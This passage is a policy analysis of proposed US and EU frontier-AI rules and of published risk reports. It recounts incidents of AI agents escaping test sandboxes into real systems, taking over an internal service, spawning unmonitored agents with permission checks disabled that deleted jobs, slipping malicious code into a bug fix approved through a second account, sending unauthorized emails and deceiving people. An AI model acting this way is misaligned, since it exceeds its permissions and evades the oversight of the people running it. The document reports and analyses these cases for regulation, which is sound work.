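The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that covers the one-in-fifty case, because a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, and this one exists now. The developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant, and courts usually try to give each word in a statute some effect. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan repeats the definition without settling the point. Even on the literal reading, the Secretary could act but would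 not have to, and might well wait for clearer signs of danger if a lawsuit seemed likely.

A very large developer's outside verifier would also have to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If the benefits did not outweigh the risk, the verifier would recommend changes, and the developer would have 14 days to describe in writing what it had done or planned to do about them. The bill does not expressly require the developer to follow the recommendations, though the Commerce Department would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

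Anthropic's draft would probably require the developer only to publish its findings in this case, since the risk has to be imminent as well as foreseeable. The company took a broader position in June, when it argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have the power to stop or discourage the release of any model with "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". A one-in-fifty chance fits that description quite well. Amodei's "unacceptable risk" could also cover it if the regulator set its limit low enough.

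California's shutdown power would probably not apply, because it is hard to call a danger an emergency when there is no sign that it is imminent. The state's proposed baseline standards might still require stronger safeguards. So the proposals that would most clearly have restrained this developer are SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and the earlier version of the RAISE Act, which New York has since amended.

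### Defining "reasonable" and "imminent"

The law already applies the word "reasonable" to drivers, doctors and manufacturers, and SB 53 relies on it in its good-faith exception. Companies object that they cannot obey a standard nobody can define. Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable" in the Senate draft, and New York never quantified "unreasonable". But a company that builds models costing billions of dollars can afford lawyers to interpret the standard.

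The probability is a bigger problem than the word. Nobody measures a one-in-fifty chance of an attack the way an engineer measures a valve's failure rate. If a second team of testers put the chance at one in 500, the amount worth spending to prevent the $100 billion epidemic would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. A company that wanted to release its model would have a reason to prefer the second team.

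Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing thresholds in advance, as Amodei suggests, and stating them in terms of test results. A rule against selling a model whose filters let through more than a certain share of dangerous answers would be much easier to apply than a rule about unreasonable risk. It would also become outdated sooner, so an agency would have to keep revising it.

The FRONTIER Act weighs benefits against risks, so it also requires an uncertain estimate of the benefits. At the legal minimum of $1 billion in damage, the expected loss in the one-in-fifty case is only $20 million, and almost any popular model would produce more benefit than that. The test would therefore restrain a developer mainly when the possible catastrophe was far larger than the minimum. The people who benefit may also be different from the people at risk.

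"Imminent" is a poor trigger for biological weapons. Someone who got a model's help with making a virus might then need months to get materials and practise the laboratory work, and would have good reason to tell nobody. By the time officials could see that an attack was near, that person would already have received the model's help. The word works better for a model that is spreading through computer networks, because officials can see the danger coming.

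Supporters of an imminence test are right that a power to close down a product overnight needs strict limits. But Congress could keep the test for orders issued without notice and set a lower standard for orders that follow a full hearing. This would be a modest change, because the FRONTIER Act already treats orders without notice as a special case.

### Stopping a model that was safe

Even if the estimates were perfect, an official who stopped every model with a one-in-fifty risk of catastrophe would prevent nothing in 49 cases out of 50. Each time, the companies would lose money, customers would lose a useful tool, and critics would call the official an alarmist. These losses can be large. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA.

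A stop may have been worth its cost even if it later looks like a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stop costs $1 billion and the possible catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is one in fifty, the expected loss is $2 billion, so the stop is worthwhile if it removes at least half the risk. It will remove very little if the company waits 45 days and then releases the same model with the same filters. Most of the benefit comes from repairs made during the stop, so it matters that an order under the FRONTIER Act would have to describe any corrective action that could end the danger.

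A narrower order could also be far less disruptive. The Secretary could restrict a model only for certain users or purposes, or only until the company added a particular safeguard. For the virus finding, the order might block advanced biology questions only from customers whose identity the company had not checked.

Opponents also fear that stop orders would help foreign rivals. Trump points to competition with China, and Amodei opposes a pause partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first. A 45-day order against one model would slow development much less than a pause, although repeated orders could add up, particularly if they also covered training and research.

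Rejecting these bills would not protect companies from costly suspensions either, since the federal government suspended Anthropic's models without any of the bills in force. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company that feared arbitrary decisions might be better off with a law that guaranteed it written reasons, a hearing and a time limit.

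### Whether officials know enough

Merve Hickok told a House committee in 2023 that the US government lacked the expertise to manage rapid changes in AI (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). The Commerce Department has since gained its own AI safety researchers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though it may not have enough of them.

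The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release theirs if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would bind them only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors. The small number of labs also makes the shortage of experts seem more manageable, since a few dozen good specialists would meet much of the need.

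A duty of care also leaves officials with less to work out for themselves. If a company must prove that it has taken reasonable steps, officials can look for weak points in its argument, which is easier than building the opposing case from nothing. But the company would choose the evidence, and officials could not ask about a bad test result they did not know about.

Anthropic's draft addresses a different worry, that officials might misuse the power to order a stop. The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee, and the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon before it suspended the company's models. A judge is more independent but usually knows less about AI and takes longer. The FRONTIER Act gives the first decision to the Secretary and lets a judge overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Letting the Secretary act before a judge reviews the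 decision seems better for a fast-moving danger, provided the first order expires quickly.

A decision to stop a system is also useless if the company cannot carry it out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that got past several fail-safes and kept running until someone intervened manually. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* California's verified protocols would serve the same purpose.

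### What a decision-maker has to be told

An official has to know about a danger before ordering a stop. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order must identify the model and describe "with reasonable particularity" the circumstances that create the danger. A general assessment that biological risk had risen somewhat would not be enough. The hypothetical report on the virus would give the Secretary most of the information needed for an order.

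Under the bill, the Secretary's department would receive some of this information. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control and unauthorized access to model weights even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 5 takeover before the attack on Hugging Face. But the Secretary's power to act on that report would have been too narrow, because halting the tests would have required finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which the evidence at the time hardly supported.

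The Secretary could easily learn late about a dangerous capability that has caused no incident. A developer that discovers the capability before release has until the day it deploys the model to publish its assessment results, so the Secretary might read about the danger when customers already have the model. If the developer discovers the capability after release, the bill requires no immediate report. A very large developer's verifier could uncover the finding, but the developer has to open its records only on request, and the verifier may not know what to request. Smaller frontier developers would have no verifier, although the Secretary could stop their models too.

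Under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours begin when an evaluator completes an assessment. If the company's own staff found a danger a week after the evaluators had left, it might go unreported until the next review. Evaluators paid by the developer might also hesitate to report a danger, even though the draft forbids tying their pay to the result. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a reason to report dangers, because they can lose their licenses if they miss a problem and approve a model that proves too dangerous.

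A ban on release depends less on reporting at first, because the developer already knows what its testers found. But the Attorney General cannot enforce the ban without knowing what they found too. The first version of the RAISE Act therefore paired its ban with a duty to report, within 72 hours, events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a serious failure of technical controls. New York's final text has neither the ban nor that wider reporting duty.

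## How the European Union requires assessments to be updated

A developer that has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI must revise its risk assessment when it has good reason to think the assessment no longer holds. No US state clearly imposes that duty. The European rules also require the developer to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and to hold back or change the model if any risk is not. But the developer judges acceptability by its own criteria. Lawyers also disagree about whether the rules cover a model still in testing.

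The rules are based on the AI Act, which the EU agreed in 2024. Article 55 applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" on the EU market. According to *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, by the European Commission (the EU's executive), these companies must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025.

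The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, it sets no minimum harm and does not require a single incident, so thousands of small frauds could count together. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

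Article 55 leaves the method largely open, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) offers one. Its Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. The independent experts who drafted the chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

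### Assessing a model before release

A company first identifies the systemic risks of its model. Measure 2.1 requires it to include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The company must then look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, whereas SB 53 has a closed list of risks. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

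Searching for unlisted risks would be new for much of the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published frameworks of 12 developers, and most scored close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2), gathers background evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be (Measures 3.1 to 3.4). The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. Independent outsiders must normally test the model too.

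The company then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable risk levels in terms of what a model can do. For example, a company might set one level at the point where a model makes a novice twice as likely to complete a certain laboratory procedure. The company must explain why its levels keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin in case its tests were weak, its safeguards fail or the model improves later.

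The company must put all of this in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.3 requires much more than the summary required by SB 53. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, an account of how the company scored them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards. An official could therefore read some of the model's answers and judge whether the company had described them fairly.

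To prepare for later updates, Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify accepting the risks and list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. A company that relied on a sandbox, for example, would probably have to state that its justification would fail if a model could get out.

### What starts an update

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The measure gives five examples:

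- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed or will change materially, for example through further training.
- The model's uses, or the systems it is built into, have changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, such as much better test methods or evidence that the old tests did not reflect real conditions.

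A "similar" model can belong to another company. If Anthropic had comparable models and relied on comparable sandboxes, it could therefore have had to reconsider its own report after OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach.

An update involves a full new assessment, though the company can reuse parts that are still sound. The deadlines depend on what prompted the update.

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
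| New model | AI Office has the report by the time the model goes on the EU market |
| Deliberate change to a model on the market | Company finishes the update before releasing the changed version |
| Any other ground for an update | "Within a reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of it |
| Company approves an update | AI Office has it within five business days |
| Nothing in particular has happened | Every six months, for the company's most capable models on the market |

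A company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The AI Office can also accept a report up to 15 business days late from a company acting in good faith, to avoid holding up a release. The company must still explain without delay why it considers the risks acceptable.

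The weak point is that the European Commission's Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" to finish an update and sets exact deadlines only for delivering it once finished. A slow company could therefore take months over a new assessment and still deliver it on time.

The company must also update its framework. Measure 1.3 requires a review every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. Near misses are among the reasons listed. California also requires a yearly review, but it does not require an earlier one, whatever the company discovers.

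### When a risk is not acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a company may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If it can't judge them acceptable, or foresees that it soon won't be able to, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. This can mean not releasing the model, restricting who may use it, or withdrawing or recalling it. The company must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

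Like SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, the Code requires the developer to hold back without waiting for an order. SB 1047 would have set a legal standard of unreasonable risk, but the Code lets each signatory write its own. The company developing the model with a one-in-fifty chance of enabling a deadly attack would have to explain why its criteria allowed that risk, but the Code sets no numerical limit that would rule it out.

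Companies have so far been bad at writing such criteria. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" that nobody could measure. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clear justification. The study assessed what companies had written, not how they behaved. The Code, however, does require measurable levels and a record of every change, which would at least give the AI Office something definite to challenge.

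### Serious incidents and near misses

The Act defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to even one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Measure 9.3 sets deadlines according to the kind of harm. Each deadline starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

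| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company must send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. The final report includes an analysis of the root cause and any safeguards that failed.

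The table includes cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's list of harms does not, so a company could argue that it has to report a hack only if the hack also caused one of the listed harms. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) doesn't settle this, because it covers a different group of AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company must consider near misses when it identifies risks, and a near miss can oblige it to update its model report. Near misses do not need their own incident reports, but a report on a serious incident must mention any pattern of near misses that seems connected to it.

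The distinction would have mattered on July 5, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its internal services. If the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach, and if the rules covered the test, OpenAI's first report would have been due on July 10, the day before the agents compromised Hugging Face. If the takeover was only a near miss, OpenAI would have had a "reasonable" time to revise its assessment, and the attack would probably have come before the revision.

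### What the public sees

The AI Office sees the model report with only the redactions that national security law requires, and it must keep trade secrets confidential. The public may see very little, because Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and it does not have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

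California partly reverses this. Large developers there must always publish a summary with a new frontier model, but no official receives the full test results behind it. European officials are therefore better placed to notice a misleading summary, although the public in Europe isn't guaranteed a summary at all.

### The virus finding in Europe

The company that made the virus finding on May 4, two months after release, doesn't legally have to file anything in California. If it has signed the Code and sells the model in Europe, it has to update its model report there, even though the model hasn't changed since March, because the new prompts show that the March assessment was materially inaccurate.

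The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations, so the report might still take weeks. A company that took 20 business days from May 4 would finish testing on May 29. If it approved the new report on June 5, the AI Office would have it by June 12, more than five weeks after the discovery. Under Moran's bill, the Secretary of Commerce would hear of the discovery by May 11.

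The European Union's rules do better at making a company act on a risk. The company would have to decide whether the risk was still acceptable, and if it wasn't, the company couldn't simply go on selling the model. Blocking only one style of prompt, as the company did in the invented report, would be hard to defend under any sensible criteria. The company would probably have to restrict advanced biology questions or improve the filters, and the AI Office could later ask why it had waited.

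The AI Office could also warn other developers, within the limits of confidentiality. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to consider relevant information that the office sends them, so they would have to take such a warning into account when they next assessed their models.

### Whether the rules bind

A company can decline to sign the Code, but it must then show another way that it complies with the Act, as Delaney and colleagues point out. Signing does not prove compliance. The Commission enforces the Act, which does not contain the Code's detailed deadlines. If a company that never signed failed to update an assessment, the Commission would have to argue that the Act's general duty to assess and reduce risk requires updates. That reading seems fair, since a company cannot reduce a risk it has stopped assessing, but no court has ruled on it.

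The bigger dispute concerns models in testing. Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, takes this and Article 2(8) to mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Another exemption, Article 2(6) in the text on ETO AGORA, covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a company testing its next product would struggle to use it.

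Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, say the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disagrees. He told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. A Commission official gave the press a narrower interpretation, saying the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

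The official's reading is convenient but has little support in the text of Article 3(63), where the test depends on whether a company has put the model on the market and escapes are not mentioned. The reading would also make the rules much less useful as a warning system, because the duty to assess the sandbox would begin only after the sandbox had failed and someone outside had felt the effects.

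The Commission has a stronger argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and was already available to customers. If OpenAI had also put Sol on the European market, the exemption no longer applies to it, because the exemption covers only research done before a model is put on that market. OpenAI had turned off the usual filters for the test, but that shouldn't matter because the Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model.

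The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that building a model into a system for the company's own use can count as putting it on the market, and that the exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. But the Act defines own use as use "in the Union", so it might cover engineers in a Dublin office and not their colleagues in San Francisco, although a model could escape from either office.

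### The Commission's questions

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect and about three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a company 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In October, Euronews reported that the office had sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One question was whether the companies run their models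 in environments the models can't escape.

On November 6 the office sent both companies further questions about their incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the office wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She confirmed that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and believed that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

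Her account is the best evidence so far of how compulsory reporting works for frontier labs, and the evidence is mixed. Officials in Brussels received reports of events that California's emergency office did not consider reportable. Yet they still had to ask how many incidents there were, which is information a good reporting system should have provided. Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident are also of little use if the company doesn't monitor its agents closely.

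KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received replies to its requests on November 24, and that officials also want to know how the companies have changed their risk assessments since the summer. That question directly concerns the duty to update. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption.

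The Commission had not announced any proceedings by December 6. Its spokesperson had confirmed only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Other labs may face questions too. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

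The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, and Benifei considers that far too few. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had backed a target of 200 staff for implementing the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. The office also depends on access to models that mostly come from the United States. After US export control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again.

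## What published risk assessments have revealed

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described specific dangers, with evidence, that no US law required them to disclose. This gives partial support to opponents of a duty to report specific risks, who can argue that developers already publish the dangers that matter. But although OpenAI told the public about a dangerous new capability within a day, Anthropic took about four months to reveal that it had run models for nearly a year without their biological safeguards. And when Anthropic assessed one of its models in February, it did not know that an early version had already broken into a real computer system.

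### The documents

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers their timing, contents, redactions and outside review. The first appeared in February 2026 and the second, *Risk Report* (2026), on August 14. Between the two, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers a single model, Mythos Preview. OpenAI rates its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It described the dangers of its Astra model in a series of posts that began with *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

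| Document | Dangers covered | Main evidence | Withheld | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, February | Misaligned models, automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons | Arguments and test results | One whole appendix and some shorter passages | In August, Anthropic raised one of the February ratings from "very low" to "low" |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview update, April | Misaligned behaviour by one model | Tests of the model, and attacks on part of the monitoring system | Sensitive passages | After three days, Anthropic clarified that the attacks had tested one component of the monitoring and not all of it |
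| Anthropic's risk report, August | As in February | Arguments, test results and accounts of incidents | One whole incident, some limits of its security, ways to disable monitoring | Anthropic reported a newly found break-in separately in September |
| OpenAI's posts on Astra, August and September | Hacking by users, unauthorized actions by the model | Benchmark scores, expert tests, refusal rates | Details of unpatched software flaws | "Cannot rule out" the highest danger level became "meets" it after 25 days |

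### What Anthropic named, and what it left out

Much of the August report is a general assessment. Anthropic describes eight ways a misaligned model could do serious harm, such as planting a hidden weakness in code for a later model to exploit, copying itself out of the company, or keeping agents running inside it without permission. Anthropic argues that current models probably cannot do such things secretly, and lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

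Most of the specific findings in published risk assessments are in their accounts of incidents. A cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record to confirm this. It has since blocked that route, although its monitoring still does not cover every employee. This account describes the failure, how it happened and the remaining weakness, which is most of what a report on a specific risk would contain.

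Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model that its staff use heavily, although SB 53 did not require a transparency report for it. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the company's most capable released model. Anthropic admitted it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

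The most surprising omission is hacking, which has no chapter or rating of its own. Thezvi understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from general release because the model was so good at hacking. It also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". After the February report, a post on LessWrong, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had suggested adding a section on "Risks Not Considered", with a reason for each omission, often just a sentence or two.

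Some redactions are easy to defend. Anthropic left out simple ways of disabling its monitoring so that future models would not learn them from training data. Other redactions make the report hard to use. It lists ten controls that protect model weights and withholds the caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so a reader cannot tell whether any particular control is sound.

Anthropic also withheld an entire incident, which the public learned about only because the company had an AI model review the draft. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model wrote that the missing incident was among the most informative about its own alignment and that Anthropic could have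 published an abstract version. It also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published these criticisms and accepted them as fair, but did not fix the problems before releasing the report.

A review by an Anthropic model is weak evidence that a report is honest, though this one was more critical than a company's press office would have been. Human reviewers had less information. For the February report, METR saw five passages that the public could not and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who examined the August report's misalignment section for METR, worked from the report alone and describe their work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's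 Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. Reviewers who have only the report can test a company's reasoning, but they cannot discover an incident the company has left out.

### Eleven months without biological filters

The most serious disclosure in the August report was that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The filters were off there from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have caught.

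Anthropic later had another of its models read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from people whose job was to provoke dangerous answers, and 62 from neither group. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the deliberate provocations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But it wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the contractors' employers, and that the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

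This is good evidence for people who trust general reports, because Anthropic volunteered an embarrassing failure in detail and corrected its earlier assessment. In February, while the filters were still off, it had rated one kind of chemical and biological risk "very low" without considering the contractors' platforms. In August it changed the February rating to "low".

But the filters were running again in April, and the public did not learn of the gap until mid-August. Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers, who also use contractors, would look for the same gaps. They could have started four months earlier. SB 53 did not require a report because the gap had led to no injury. Representative Moran's bill might not have required one either, since Anthropic would argue that serious harm was never likely. Arnold and Llerena's broader test would have covered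 the gap as a failed safeguard.

If the company had followed Anthropic's timetable and chosen to include the hypothetical virus finding of May 4, the public would have learned of it 102 days later. The August report covered events up to July 15, so a danger found on July 16 could have gone unreported until the next report, perhaps in February 2027. Anthropic didn't apply the cutoff strictly, since it included tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran between July 25 and 28. In those tests, Mythos 5 and, less often, GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions against real targets. In the worst case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to approve the change. But the institute had already published its findings on August 4, so leaving them out would have been conspicuous.

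### OpenAI's warning about Astra

OpenAI moved far faster with Astra. On August 7 it announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking capabilities, the highest level in its framework. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help;
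- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The August statement is sometimes mistaken for this announcement, but OpenAI had not yet reached that conclusion and had much less evidence then. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

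No US law required either statement, since Astra had caused no critical safety incident and was not released until September 3, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The public therefore had almost four weeks' notice it would not otherwise have had. OpenAI told the public within one day, while Moran's bill would have allowed it seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

OpenAI's brief August 7 statement gave no test scores, but it identified the model, the capability and the uncertainty about it. It also described the company's response, including pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. A first notice under a reporting law could look much like this. The fuller account followed in less than a month, so the episode also suggests that companies have little difficulty reporting before they finish testing.

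Voluntary disclosure may not work as well for other dangers. OpenAI made its announcement 17 days after admitting its role in the Hugging Face breach, when it had strong reason to look careful. The warning came with drawbacks, including a delayed release, but a model's skill at hacking can also attract customers, unlike an admission that someone forgot to turn on a filter.

OpenAI published one unflattering figure about Astra. The model refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one prompt in twelve still got past the model's training, before OpenAI's separate filters were applied. An official could do more with that figure than with a general statement that safeguards had improved.

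### Whether earlier reports warned of the break-ins

In February, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed that during internal trials the model had sometimes sent unauthorized emails to complete a task and had aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give software access to a system, NDTV reported. The model was also more willing than earlier models to deceive others when told to pursue one narrow goal, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible.

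These specific behaviours resemble what went wrong in the summer. After disclosing that its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic blamed poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that Anthropic had described both habits in previous system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards.

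Some outsiders understood the warning. On April 29, about ten weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) urged policymakers to consider what a model like Mythos Preview would do by itself when given a difficult goal, some autonomy and weakly enforced limits, and not just what a criminal might ask it to do. ExploitGym fits that description. The paper is strong evidence that general reports can teach careful readers something important.

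However, the reports did not connect the behaviour with the setting where it would cause trouble. All four break-ins by Claude models happened in tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had judged that breaking the usual protections against hacking was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That may well be true, but it did not help the companies whose systems the models entered, because the models ran without those protections in the tests.

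When Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it also did not know that an early version of the model had broken into a real system in January. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while gathering records to share with METR, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had found three break-ins but missed this one. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

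So the February rating rested on incomplete information. A duty to report would not have changed that, because Anthropic didn't know about the break-in, but a requirement to check where test models had been connecting might have revealed it. Members of Congress later asked whether anyone had warned Anthropic that such an incident could happen, and the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) lists this among the questions the company had failed to answer fully.

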